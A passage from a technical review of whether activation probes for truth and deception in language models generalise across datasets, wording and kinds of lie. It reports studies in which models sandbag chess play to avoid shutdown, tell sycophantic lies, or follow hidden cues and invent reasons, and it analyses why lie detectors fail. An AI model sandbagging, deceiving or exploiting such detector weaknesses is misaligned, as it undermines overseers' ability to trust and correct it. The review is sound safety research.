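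The scores in the targeted column are somewhat too high, because Natarajan and colleagues picked the best probe for each test set after seeing the results. A single probe chosen in advance averaged 0.721, only 0.032 above the default. When they chose the best probe on one half of a test set, it was also the best on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with 6% expected by chance. Different probes therefore seem to work best for different kinds of lies, but someone would need to know which kind to expect in order to choose the right probe.

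*Liars' Bench* (2025), by Kretschmar and colleagues, contains honest and deceptive model replies from six scenarios, with deception that includes omission and misrepresentation as well as plain falsehood. The detectors tested on it failed to generalise from one type of lie to another. *Rift* (2026) used a much easier test, changing the subject of the lie but not its type. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a probe trained on lies about geography separated lies about science and history from honest answers without error. But all three subjects used the same template for lying, and the paper warns that the probe may have learned the template.

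### Does on-policy training data solve the problem?

If probes fail because scripted lies teach them the wrong features, training on lies the model wrote itself should help. *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (Kirch et al., 2026) compares natural, incentivised, prompted and off-policy replies as training data for probes of eight behaviours. AUROC fell most for deception when the domain of the data changed. A probe that works on text from a different author may therefore still fail when the subject or situation changes too.

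Evidence from a related tool suggests that training on text the probed model wrote can help slightly. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), researchers replaced part of the training text, which came from web pages, with reasoning written by the probed model. The score on their benchmark, where 0 is chance, rose from 0.244 to 0.274. They argue that a web page's next words depend mainly on the page, while a model's own next words depend on what its activations represent.

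*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of on-policy lies. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and answer whether the assistant had lied. This changes the model's weights, whereas an activation probe is a classifier fitted to fixed activations. The test is still relevant to probes because it shows how much on-policy data can help a detector that has much more freedom to learn than a probe has.

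Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 labelled replies from eight model families in 12 settings. In one setting, the prompt says a chess-playing model will be shut down if its rating gets too high, and the model then picks a worse move. In another, earlier examples mark the correct answer with a star. The model then follows a star to a wrong answer and justifies its choice without mentioning the star. To label lies, the researchers compared answers given under pressure with answers to neutral prompts, as in the MASK benchmark. GPT-5 then reviewed the labels and changed about a quarter of them.

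They trained on half of the lie types and tested on both halves. On the types included in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other types it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the same model without fine-tuning. Combining more datasets didn't help, and most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples. Asking a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, gave 0.98 to 0.99 without fine-tuning.

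Whether a detector transferred depended on how similar the lies looked. A detector trained on models that denied being able to draw with text characters also worked on models that played chess badly on purpose. In both cases, the models pretended to lack an ability. Detectors trained on other kinds of lies almost never caught sandbagging, and those trained on factual lies didn't transfer to role-play.

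Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations. First, the model may have no access to the cause of its answer, as when it follows the star and then invents a reason. A probe has an advantage here, because it can read activations that the model can't report on. Second, some of the labelled lies may be reflexes, such as agreeing with the user when unsure. In that case there is no intention to deceive for a detector to find. Third, a role may change what the model takes to be true. The label is then wrong, and a detector trained on it learns to recognise the change of context.

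These results show that on-policy data isn't enough, but it may still help. Hopkins and colleagues don't report a matching detector trained only on scripted lies, which might have scored lower than their 0.70 to 0.75. They also note that methods based on a model's internal representations might generalise better than fine-tuning. One candidate is to change the probe's input instead of the source of its training text. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reduces the activations to the main directions along which a model's roles differ. Probes trained on these few coordinates generalised better across datasets than probes trained on the full activations, perhaps because they had fewer dataset-specific features to rely on.

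## How much of the measured transfer is due to wording or method?

A probe can score well in a new setting without detecting truth if the wording predicts the answer in both settings. It can also score badly even though the model represents truth the same way in both, for example because the probe learned a cue from the training statements whose link to truth reverses in the new setting. *How High Is 0.6?* measures how much of the transfer is due to wording by comparing each probe with a classifier that uses only the words and no language model.

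### Floor, ceiling and headroom

The floor is the accuracy that this text classifier reaches when it learns from the same statements as the probe. Its inputs are the frequencies of single words, pairs of neighbouring words and strings of two to four characters. The ceiling is the best accuracy that the full input allows, and the headroom is the gap between the two. A probe's accuracy S then becomes a share of the headroom:

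U = (S − F) / (C − F),

where F is the floor and C the ceiling. A probe that only matches the text classifier gets 0, and one that reaches the ceiling gets 1.

For example, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and tested them on Spanish–English translations. The probes scored 0.97 and the text classifier scored 0.49. With a ceiling of 1, U is (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94. This figure is approximate. If the model hasn't learned some of the words, a ceiling of 1 is too high, which makes U too low. A better text classifier might raise the floor above 0.49, which would lower U.

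Within a single dataset, the floor is near chance for most of Marks and Tegmark's statements, including those about cities (0.46). The exceptions are the number comparisons, where it is 0.99 for "larger than" and 0.97 for "smaller than". All the numbers lie between fifty-one and ninety-nine, so a "larger than" statement that ends in "than fifty-two" is almost certainly true. A probe trained and tested on these statements could classify them perfectly without representing truth.

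### Marks and Tegmark's transfers against the wording floor

To measure transfer, *How High Is 0.6?* trains the text classifier on one dataset and applies it unchanged to another, the same way a probe would be tested. The table uses difference-of-means probes on LLaMA-2, and chance is 0.50.

| Training statements | Test statements | Wording floor | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than, smaller than | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
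| Cities, negated cities | Negated Spanish translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Larger than | Smaller than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

Wording can't explain the first two transfers. In the other two, the text classifier does worse than guessing. The "larger than" and "smaller than" sets each contain all 1,980 ordered pairs of the same 45 numbers, so every pair appears in both sets with opposite labels. If the classifier learns from one set that statements ending in "than fifty-two" are usually true, it will usually be wrong about them in the other.

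The city statements work similarly, since the negated set repeats every city and country with "not" inserted and the label flipped. The floor of 0.35 comes from a classifier built from decision trees that had memorised some of the pairs, while a linear text classifier scored 0.47. Neither could predict unseen pairs, so there was little basis for choosing between them, and the 0.35 reflects the chosen classifier more than the statements.

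The formula for U doesn't make sense when the floor is this low. With a floor of 0.00, tossing a coin would recover half of the headroom, and the 13B probe would recover 7% of it despite being wrong 93% of the time. A true floor can't be below chance, because a classifier with no useful cue can guess at random. *How High Is 0.6?* therefore doesn't normalise these two transfers and compares their raw accuracies instead.

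On "smaller than", the 13B probe fails almost as completely as the text classifier, so it probably learned something close to "the first number is bigger", which fits its training labels as well as truth does. This agrees with Marks and Tegmark's plots of the activations, where the two kinds of comparison separate in opposite directions in the 13B model and in a common direction in the 70B model. Yet the 70B probe reaches only 0.55. A common direction in a plot doesn't guarantee transfer, because a difference-of-means probe also picks up any component that reverses between the two kinds of comparison, and that component can cancel out the common one.

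The 13B model's low score on "smaller than" comes largely from the choice of training statements. After training on both kinds of comparison, its probe scored 0.97 on Spanish translations, where the wording of number comparisons is no help. So the low score also doesn't show that the model lacks a shared representation of truth.

### Cues that a text classifier misses

A probe that beats the wording floor may still rely on cues from the model, such as the probability it assigns to the text. In LLaMA-2-70B, the log probability of a plain Spanish translation correlates with its truth at 0.95. To test this cue, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on non-factual text that ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. Some of these probes classified the Spanish translations accurately, but they did worse than chance on statements where true sentences tend to be less likely.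 The first transfer in the table could therefore come from a probe that partly detects likely text. The second is much harder to explain this way, because true negated translations tend to be less likely than false ones.

Von Klinski and colleagues built three test sets on this principle. In each, truth conflicts with one other cue. In the first, earlier examples reward wrong answers, so the model assigns the false answer a higher probability. The second is the test with Nora's private beliefs. In the third, the model is told to use square brackets, but the correct answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)" and the wrong one as "[11]", so only the wrong answer follows the instruction. Each of the eight earlier probes they tested failed at least one of the three tests.

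Question-and-answer data have stronger wording cues than Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on six surface features of an answer, including its length and how many negations and hedging words it contains. Without using the question, the classifier separated TruthfulQA's correct and incorrect reference answers with an AUROC of 0.715, based mainly on the number of negations. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, a set of correct and hallucinated answers, it reached 0.973 because the hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. A probe could transfer between two such datasets simply because both have the same bias.

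Checking only for length can miss other wording cues. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found that answer length had an AUROC of 0.546 on their version of TruthfulQA, far below their probes' scores of about 0.94. They conclude that the probes don't rely on length. But the number of negations is a better cue than length on this dataset, and a length check doesn't test for it.

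### When the model itself reads the text less well

A score can also fall because the new data contain less information for the probe to find. *How High Is 0.6?* gives an example from small transformers that combine the results of several simulated studies. The probe predicts how precise the combined evidence is, which depends partly on hidden differences between the studies. When the studies became noisier, the probe's R² (the share of variation it explains) fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe's score was 0.78 of the way from floor to ceiling before the change and 0.82 after, so the representation had not got worse.

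The same question arises for truth probes in Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. They altered true and false statements in ways that should leave the facts easy to check:

- one to five typing errors
- stray punctuation marks, as often as every five characters
- unusual word order, in the manner of Yoda from Star Wars
- machine translation into French or Spanish
- negation, with the label flipped to match

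They measured how unfamiliar each version was by its average perplexity under the model. For a text of N tokens u₁ to u_N, this is

PPL = exp[−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁)].

As a check, they counted how often six-token sequences from the statements occur in the public training data of OLMo, an open model. Versions with rarer sequences tended to have higher perplexity (the correlation between sequence frequency and perplexity was −0.69).

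The study covered ten Llama, OLMo and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using Azaria and Mitchell's statements and three question-and-answer datasets, including MMLU and TruthfulQA. On Azaria and Mitchell's original statements, a linear probe and a small neural network both had an AUROC of at least 0.96 in Llama-3.1-8B. AUROC fell as perplexity rose on all four datasets and in most models. Translation and negation were exceptions. Translation lowered AUROC considerably without making the text measurably less familiar, and negation changed neither AUROC nor familiarity.

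Haller and colleagues trained and tested each probe on altered text, so these falls don't measure transfer. They correspond to the "harder task" part of the drop between English and Urdu answers. For the same reason, the result on negation doesn't contradict the earlier failures of probes trained only on affirmative statements.

To test whether the models themselves still understood the altered text, the researchers also asked each model whether the statement was correct and recorded the probability it gave to "correct". The table shows how steeply each method's AUROC fell as perplexity rose on Azaria and Mitchell's statements.

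| Model | Neural-network probe | Linear probe | Model's own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.64 |
| OLMo-2-13B | −0.62 | −0.69 | −0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.53 | −0.98 | −0.37 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.07 | 0.00 | −0.08 |

Haller and colleagues call these slopes standardised, but some are below −1, which is impossible for a standardised slope with a single predictor. Because the scale is unclear, it is safer to compare methods within a model than to compare models. Even then, a slope can be flat because the probe was at chance from the start rather than because it is robust. This could explain why Gemma-3-4B's linear probe has a slope of 0.00 on all four datasets.

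In Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-13B, the model's own judgement declined at least as steeply as the probes. The simplest explanation is that these models understood the altered text less well, while their knowledge of the facts could still be intact. Haller and colleagues favour the explanation that the knowledge itself is fragile. They point to MMLU questions that Llama-3.1-8B answers correctly, on which the neural-network probe declined about as steeply as on the full set (−0.67 against −0.53). But they selected these questions by the model's answers to the original wording, so the model may have failed to understand the altered versions. A better test would use questions that the model still answers correctly after the change.

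For Llama-3.1-70B, by contrast, the model's own judgement held up much better than either probe, so the probing method may be at fault. The researchers tried only six of the model's 80 layers, four among the first 28 and two among the last eight, which left out most of the middle. They also chose the layer using the original statements and kept it for the altered ones, although a garbled sentence may take more layers to process.

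### Choices that raise or lower the score

Centring on the test data usually raises accuracy, but not all studies do it. Marks and Tegmark subtract each test set's own average, while Poulis and colleagues subtract the training set's average. Using the test set's average draws on information from the new setting, as does rescaling English and Arabic answers separately or centring conversations by format. It also makes the comparison with the wording floor slightly unfair, because the text classifier was not adjusted in the same way. A text classifier with an accuracy of 0.50 could in principle rank statements well but have the wrong threshold.

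Choosing the layer after seeing the results in the new setting also inflates the score. If all 32 layers of a model transfer equally well and each measured AUROC has an independent random error of 0.03, the best layer will look about 0.06 better than it is. The real inflation is smaller because neighbouring layers have similar errors. Lee and colleagues avoided it by ranking layers by cross-validation on the training data alone and averaging the probes from the best five. This gave an AUROC of 0.954, compared with 0.952 for the single best layer chosen in hindsight and 0.941 for the middle layer.

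However, they tested within each dataset, and a layer that works well there can still transfer badly, as happened with negation and with false-premise questions. Choosing the layer by its performance in a third setting, used for nothing else, would avoid both problems.

Whether a probe appears to transfer can depend on whether it is scored by AUROC or accuracy. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, the AUROC of the compliance probes hardly dropped between domains, but a threshold set to give 5% false alarms in one domain gave a median of 7% in others and at least 26% in the worst twentieth of cases. A new threshold could fix this. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) found a problem that a new threshold could not fix, in probes that detect unsafe requests with images. Probes moved to a new benchmark caught at most about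 15% of the unsafe requests at the 5% false-alarm target, even with a threshold chosen using the test labels, while probes trained on that benchmark caught 34% to 89%. The moved probes had failed to rank unsafe requests above safe ones reliably, and AUROC distinguishes this failure from a badly set threshold.

Using labels to pick a probe's sign hides reversals and inflates the scores of useless probes. If a probe's true AUROC is 0.5 and its measured value has normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05, always reporting the better sign gives 0.54 on average. For methods that don't determine a sign, such as contrast-consistent search, researchers can set it once in the training setting and keep it fixed.

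Studies that compare prompts or models also have to decide whether to train a new probe for each one. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 versions of the instruction to deceive a rival. Probes trained separately on the honest trials under each version had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 with rivals. One probe trained under a reference instruction and kept fixed scored between 0.875 and 1.000. In the most extreme case, the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986 on the same trials, although both were perfect on held-out honest trials. Most of the apparent reversal of the truth direction under some instructions was therefore in the probes, not the model. A fixed probe isn't always better. When the model had to work out the secret bit instead of reading it in the prompt, one fixed probe fell to 0.282 while a newly trained one reached 1.000.

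### A fair transfer test

A test that avoids these problems would have the following steps:

1. Fix the training statements, token, layer, sign and threshold before looking at results in the new setting. Use a third setting for any choice that the training data can't decide.
2. Keep every fact in either the training or the test data. A translation or negation of a training statement counts as the same fact.
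3. Check that the model can judge the test items in the form in which the probe will see them, and report results separately for those it gets right.
4. Run three comparisons on the same test items: a probe trained in the new setting, a text classifier trained on the same data as the transferred probe, and the model's own judgement. Give the text classifier any centring that the probe gets.
5. Include test items where truth conflicts with likely text, the speaker's belief and the instructions.
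6. Report AUROC without changing the sign, and accuracy at the original threshold. Give results after centring or with a new threshold separately, and state how much text from the new setting they used and whether it had labels.
7. Repeat the training on different samples of statements, and calculate the margin of error by resampling whole facts, because several versions of one fact are not independent evidence.

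## What does partial transfer show about uniformity?

A truth probe tested in a new setting usually does better than chance but worse than a probe trained in that setting. Some researchers conclude that a model represents truth separately for each task, while others conclude that it has a common truth direction, which most probes find only in part. The same transfer score can fit both views, and some changes of setting don't test uniformity at all.

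### What uniformity covers

Herrmann and Levinstein apply uniformity to subject domains and treat consistency across rewordings as part of coherence, another of their four requirements. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" describe the same situation, so a decoder should extract the same belief from both. Translating a sentence also rewords it, as does turning "Paris is in France" into a question and answer. A probe's failure in another language or format is therefore mainly evidence against coherence. It is also evidence against uniformity if the decoder has to change with the language or format, because uniformity also requires a single decoding scheme.

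Neither requirement covers changes during a conversation, such as the reversal in Gemma's scores on questions about chakras. Herrmann and Levinstein think it may be reasonable to expect some stability within a conversation, but they leave open whether belief requires it.

The labels also matter, because uniformity is about how a model represents truth. A probe for deception, or for whether the model's own answer is right, tests uniformity only indirectly. Most studies that argue about a common direction use such probes.

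Herrmann and Levinstein also treat uniformity as relative to the methods available. For example, the best layer for reading a sentence's truth may depend on the sentence's complexity. A method that used a rule to choose the layer could then be highly uniform, if the rule worked across many domains, while a probe fixed at one layer would not be. Poulis and colleagues found early-layer reversals on negated statements, which show how much the choice of layer can matter. A failed transfer therefore shows a lack of uniformity relative to a particular kind of probe.

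### How a transfer score can mislead

A small example shows how a transfer score can be low even when two settings share a truth direction, and high when they don't. Let g, a and b be perpendicular vectors of length 1. The average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones is g + 2a in setting A and g + 2b in setting B. True and false statements therefore differ along g in both settings, but they differ twice as much along a, in setting A only, and along b, in setting B only. Within each class, activations have a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction.

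If a probe has direction w and the true-minus-false difference in a setting is δ, then

AUROC = Φ(w · δ / (0.5 √2 |w|)),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. A difference-of-means probe trained on A has w = g + 2a. In A, w · δ is 5 and the AUROC is Φ(3.16) = 0.999. In B, w · δ is only 1, because a contributes nothing there and only adds noise, and the AUROC falls to Φ(0.63) = 0.74. A probe along g alone would score Φ(1.41) = 0.92 in both settings. Training on A doesn't find g alone, because a helps so much in A.

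Without g, the differences are 2a and 2b, and the two settings share no direction. A probe trained on equal amounts of data from the two settings points along a + b and scores Φ(2) = 0.98 in each. The table adds a third setting, C, which has its own direction c and is not used in training.

| Probe | A, with g | B, with g | C, with g | A, without g | B, without g | C, without g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
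| Trained on A | 0.999 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.998 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Trained on A and B | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| g alone | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | – | – | – |

The probe trained on both A and B scores almost the same in those settings whether or not g exists. Only its score in the held-out setting C can be used to distinguish the two cases.

Training on more settings helps. With g present, a probe trained on ten settings would score 0.88 in a new one, close to the 0.92 that g gives. Without g, the probe would score only 0.81 even in the settings it was trained on, because it adds up ten unrelated directions. Success across many pooled settings is therefore better evidence than success across two, but how much better depends on the noise. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.25 instead of 0.5, the probe without g would still score 0.96 in all ten settings.

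The direction g could represent truth, but it could equally represent a wording cue that correlates with truth in both settings. The example therefore doesn't show that a common truth direction underlies every case of partial transfer.

### The case for separate codes

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim against a common direction. They had three models with up to 8 billion parameters answer questions from seven datasets, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic word problems. A language model judged the answers, and the researchers trained a logistic regression probe for each dataset. The main results come from the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, at the token that ends the answer.

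Probes transferred between the three datasets that mostly test recall of facts, but not to or from the biology and arithmetic datasets. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, though the probes for two of the factual datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, had a similarity above 0.7. The researchers conclude that models probably have several geometries of truth that are "irreconcilable and highly task-dependent".

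They back this up with further tests. In one, they restricted the probe for each dataset to weighted sums of the other six datasets' probes. The restricted probe did worse than the dataset's own probe, which they take as direct evidence that the directions are orthogonal. But the same thing happens in the vector example when all the settings share g. The best weighted sum of six other probes would score 0.86 in a new setting, compared with 0.999 for that setting's own probe. To find out whether the directions have anything in common, the restricted probe has to be compared with chance.

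Another test compared a probe trained on all seven datasets with the sum of the seven separate probes, and the two did about equally well. Azizian and colleagues argue that overlapping directions would have interfered with each other when added, so the directions must be nearly orthogonal. But in the example, the parts along g reinforce each other when added, and the pooled probe points the same way as the sum whether or not g exists, so their similar performance is no evidence either way.

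They also trained sparse probes, using a penalty that sets most of the 3,584 weights to zero. For most pairs of datasets, the remaining weights overlapped by less than 15%. This is weak evidence too, because if many of the activation's numbers carry the same information, two sparse probes can easily keep different ones.

The paper's best evidence comes from holding out one of seven datasets at a time. Probes trained on the other six did substantially worse on the held-out dataset than a probe trained on that dataset. Replacing the linear probe with 16 small networks and a gate that chooses between them didn't help. This counts against a strong direction for answer correctness that all the datasets share, or at least one that ordinary training would find.

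The drop has two other possible causes. First, the activations form separate clusters for different datasets, and models tend to make more mistakes on some datasets than on others. A probe trained on a mixture can predict mistakes partly by recognising the dataset, which doesn't help it rank answers within a new dataset. Centring each dataset and balancing its right and wrong answers before training would remove this cue. Second, the labels mark the model's own mistakes, and a slip in arithmetic may affect the activations differently from a forgotten fact about biology. A model could have several signals for its mistakes and still represent the truth of statements in one way.

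Partial transfer makes probes much less useful in practice. Azizian and colleagues tried to set thresholds so that a probe would accept no more than 30% of the wrong answers in an unseen dataset. With ordinary thresholds, the probes accepted 34% of wrong answers and 52% of right ones on average. A more cautious method designed for several tasks accepted only 9% of wrong answers, but it also accepted only 24% of right ones.

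### Low cosine similarity is weak evidence

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) also found nearly orthogonal directions, but some of them transferred anyway. For each of three tests (ARC science questions, MMLU biology questions and TruthfulQA), they computed a direction as the average difference between correct and incorrect answers. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, every pair of these directions had a cosine similarity between −0.16 and 0.16. Yet using the ARC direction to choose answers to the MMLU biology questions gave accuracy 20.4 percentage points higher than using the model's own probabilities. The direction computed from MMLU examples gave no improvement.

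The researchers think MMLU's example sets were too small and noisy, with only 10 to 30 questions per subject. Such noise also lowers the cosine, because random errors in two directions rarely point the same way. The ARC direction came from 50 questions, and its length was nine times the average standard deviation of a single dimension. With 1,536 dimensions, sampling error should make up roughly 1,536 / (50 × 9²), or 38%, of its squared length.

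On TruthfulQA, the ARC direction improved on Qwen's own probabilities by 4.8 points, while a direction from TruthfulQA's own examples improved on them by 41.5 points. The authors interpret this as a sign that different kinds of correctness have separate subspaces. It could also be like the probe trained on A, where a small common part is outweighed by a large specific one.

### Directions of different generality

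Ying and colleagues propose that both camps are partly right. Their "truthfulness spectrum hypothesis" is that a model has some directions that mark truth in every domain, some that mark it in a few, and some that mark it in only one. Training a probe on a single domain produces a mixture of these directions, such as the g + 2a that results from training on A.

They tested five kinds of truth:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
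- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical ("If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C")
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical, where the assistant says whether a described action is wrong

In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of these five domains worked well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitional statements had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements. This is much better evidence of a common direction than pooled training provides, because the probe was trained without any labels from the second domain. If the two domains had nothing in common, its AUROC would have been about 0.5.

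The common factor might still partly reflect wording. For four of the five kinds of truth, Gemini 3 Pro wrote true statements and then altered them to make false ones, sometimes just by adding "not". As a result, "not" tends to appear more often in the false statements in all four sets, and a probe trained on one set could use this cue on another. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their generated statements may contain spurious features. One could measure how much wording matters by training a classifier on the words alone for one kind of truth and testing it on another.

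The ordinary cosine between these probes was near zero for most pairs, including the definitional and empirical probes that transferred almost perfectly. The weighted cosine that did predict transfer is

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B),

where Σ is the covariance of the test activations. Ying and colleagues leave a theoretical account of its success to future work, but part of the explanation is simple. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If probe B separates true from false almost perfectly there, any probe whose scores closely follow B's must also separate them well. (In the vector example, the probes for A and B have an ordinary cosine of 0.2 and a weighted cosine of 0.45 in setting B.) The weighted cosine therefore describes transfer in another way, and it adds little independent evidence that two domains have a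 common code.

To find both general and domain-specific directions, the researchers trained a probe on all domains together, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this several times. The first general direction had an accuracy between 0.85 and 1.00 in every domain. After removing the general directions, and some that only certain domains shared, they trained new probes on single domains. These probes were accurate in their own domain and close to chance in the others.

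The second result is firmer and shows that the activations contain domain-specific marks of truth. Similarly, Bürger and colleagues could still classify city statements after removing both of their directions. The general directions are less certain because they come from training on pooled data, which can produce a general direction by adding up specific ones. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

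The same doubt applies to the probe trained on all domains. It did well even on two kinds of lying on which the other probes failed, but both kinds were in its training data. It also did well on three older deception tests, on insider trading, sandbagging and role-play, which seem to have been left out of its training data. But some probes trained on a single kind of truth also transferred to those tests, so this result is weak evidence about the two difficult kinds of lying. Training a probe on everything except one of those two kinds, then testing it on that kind, would be a better check.

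### Two kinds of lying that break the pattern

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is one difficult case. Ying and colleagues first asked Llama-3.3-70B science and mathematics questions to get its normal answers. They then asked again after a message in which a supposed expert preferred a particular answer. If the model abandoned its original answer to agree with the expert, they counted the reply as a lie. In the honest comparison cases, the expert preferred the model's original answer. The model agrees with the expert in both groups, so a probe can't distinguish them by detecting agreement.

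In the other case, a prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, and a true or false statement follows. Ying and colleagues count the true statements as lies because the user asked for false ones. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of about 0.55 on both kinds of lying.

In the opposite direction, a probe trained on the inverted labels scored about 0.28 on the ordinary kinds of truth. The labels alone could produce this score, without any reversal in the model. A probe that learned only truth from these labels would learn it backwards and score near 0 on ordinary statements. A probe that learned only whether the model had complied with the user might score about 0.5. A score of 0.28 suggests a mixture of the two, and it is weak evidence that the model represents truth differently after the dishonest prompt.

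The score of 0.55 is harder to reconcile with a single truth direction. Ordinary probes that tracked only the truth of statements would have scored near 0 on the inverted labels. Instead, they barely separated true statements from false ones after the dishonest prompt. Either the prompt disturbed the direction, or the probes respond to both truth and the prompt's instruction, and the two effects cancel.

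The August re-test of deception probes on smaller models shows clearer reversals. Flipping the sign of the role-play probes' scores would make them useful on sandbagging. But as *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes* points out, this can't be a general correction, because choosing the sign requires labelled examples from the new dataset.

Uniformity can also change during training. Factual probes scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, before chat training, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Qwen models showed a similar decline, but only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily. Ying and colleagues suggest that chat training moves sycophancy away from other kinds of falsehood, which might help explain why chat models are more sycophantic.

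The drop could occur even if chat training did not weaken the common direction. In the vector example, transfer from A to B falls from 0.74 to 0.62 if the difference in A changes from g + 2a to about g + 4.5a. The common part, g, is as strong as before, but the probe depends on it less.

### Removing what doesn't transfer

If a probe fails because it mixes general and specific directions, removing the specific ones should restore transfer. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested this in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. (OOD stands for "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data.) They trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on replies in role-play scenarios and restricted them to some of the first 100 principal components, which are directions at right angles to each other, ordered by how much the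 activations vary along them.

The researchers added components one by one, always choosing the one that most improved AUROC on the new dataset, and stopped after 8 to 15 on average. The probe's weights came only from role-play, but the choice of components used labels from the new dataset. They also tried a method without those labels, in which a language model read the role-play examples at the two ends of each component and rated how well the contrast would carry over to other situations. The probe then used the 19 components with the highest rating in two runs.

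| New dataset | All dimensions | Components chosen with labels | Components chosen by a language model | Probe trained on the new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading report | 0.706 | 0.929 | 0.881 | 0.936 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.832 | 0.662 | 0.869 |

(A third dataset, also on insider trading, already gave 0.874 with all dimensions, which left little room for improvement.)

The results in the second column could appear without a common code, even though they resemble the vector example, where dropping a from g + 2a raises the AUROC in B from 0.74 to 0.92 without any change in the model. If each component's relation to deception in role-play had nothing to do with its relation to deception in insider trading, the two relations would still have the same sign for about half of the components by chance, and the search would pick those components. Yoo and Skapars tested the selection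 on held-out replies from the same dataset, but such chance agreements would hold for those replies too.

Only five components appeared in more than one of the three datasets' selections, which is hardly more than chance would give. The selections from the full datasets contained 13, 7 and 14 components. If selections of those sizes were drawn at random from 100 components, three or four components would appear in more than one on average. If the search had found one general subspace, it should have chosen many of the same components for all three datasets.

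The components chosen by the language model are better evidence because they were chosen without labels from the new datasets. They closed 78% of the gap between the first two columns on insider trading, but only 25% on sandbagging. So some of what distinguishes honest from deceptive role-play seems to carry over to insider trading. These results come from one model and one training dataset, and the labels mark deception rather than whether statements are true.

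### One direction or a subspace?

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested whether deception lies along a single direction or needs a subspace of several dimensions, using Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Probes with one principal component had AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.80, while probes with five or more recovered the signal. Kumar rejects the single-direction hypothesis and describes deception as spread over many features, each too weak to distinguish from chance.

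The number of components doesn't settle the question, however. A linear probe on five components combines them into one weighted sum, so it uses a single direction. Principal components follow the largest variation in the activations, which may come from the topic or style of the text. The result for one component therefore shows only that deception doesn't align with that component. On the original data, Kumar's full linear probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998, so one direction was enough there.

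Transfer between datasets is better evidence against a single direction for all kinds of deception. In *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes*, the lowest AUROC Kumar found between datasets was 0.147. Kumar also found that differences in the best layer for each dataset did not cause the failures.

Pooled training needs to be tested on held-out data, and Kumar's experiment on style does this. Probes trained on plain text failed when the style changed, but probes trained on several styles averaged 0.979 to 0.983 on styles that were not in the training data. If each style had its own unrelated direction for deception, these scores would have been near 0.5. The model must therefore have a signal for deception that many styles share, which training on plain text alone had failed to isolate. But a new style is closer to a rewording than to a new subject, so this result supports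 coherence more than uniformity.

The held-out results are worse for types of lies. Hopkins and colleagues' fine-tuned detectors did well only on the types used in training. Training and testing on all the types together would have produced a high score and hidden this failure.

### Why a common code might form

It isn't obvious why learning to predict text should give a model a truth direction. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that it does so because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. After a statement that the Moon landing was a hoax, for instance, a model can predict the next words better by assigning more probability to other falsehoods, such as that the Earth is flat.

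They tested this idea on very small transformers with artificial data. Each example contains two facts, such as the capital of France and the nationality of Churchill. With probability ρ, both answers are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that recognises whether the first answer is correct can adjust its prediction of the second. With a large number of possible answers, this saves an average of

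H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits per example. The saving is a full bit when half of the examples are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

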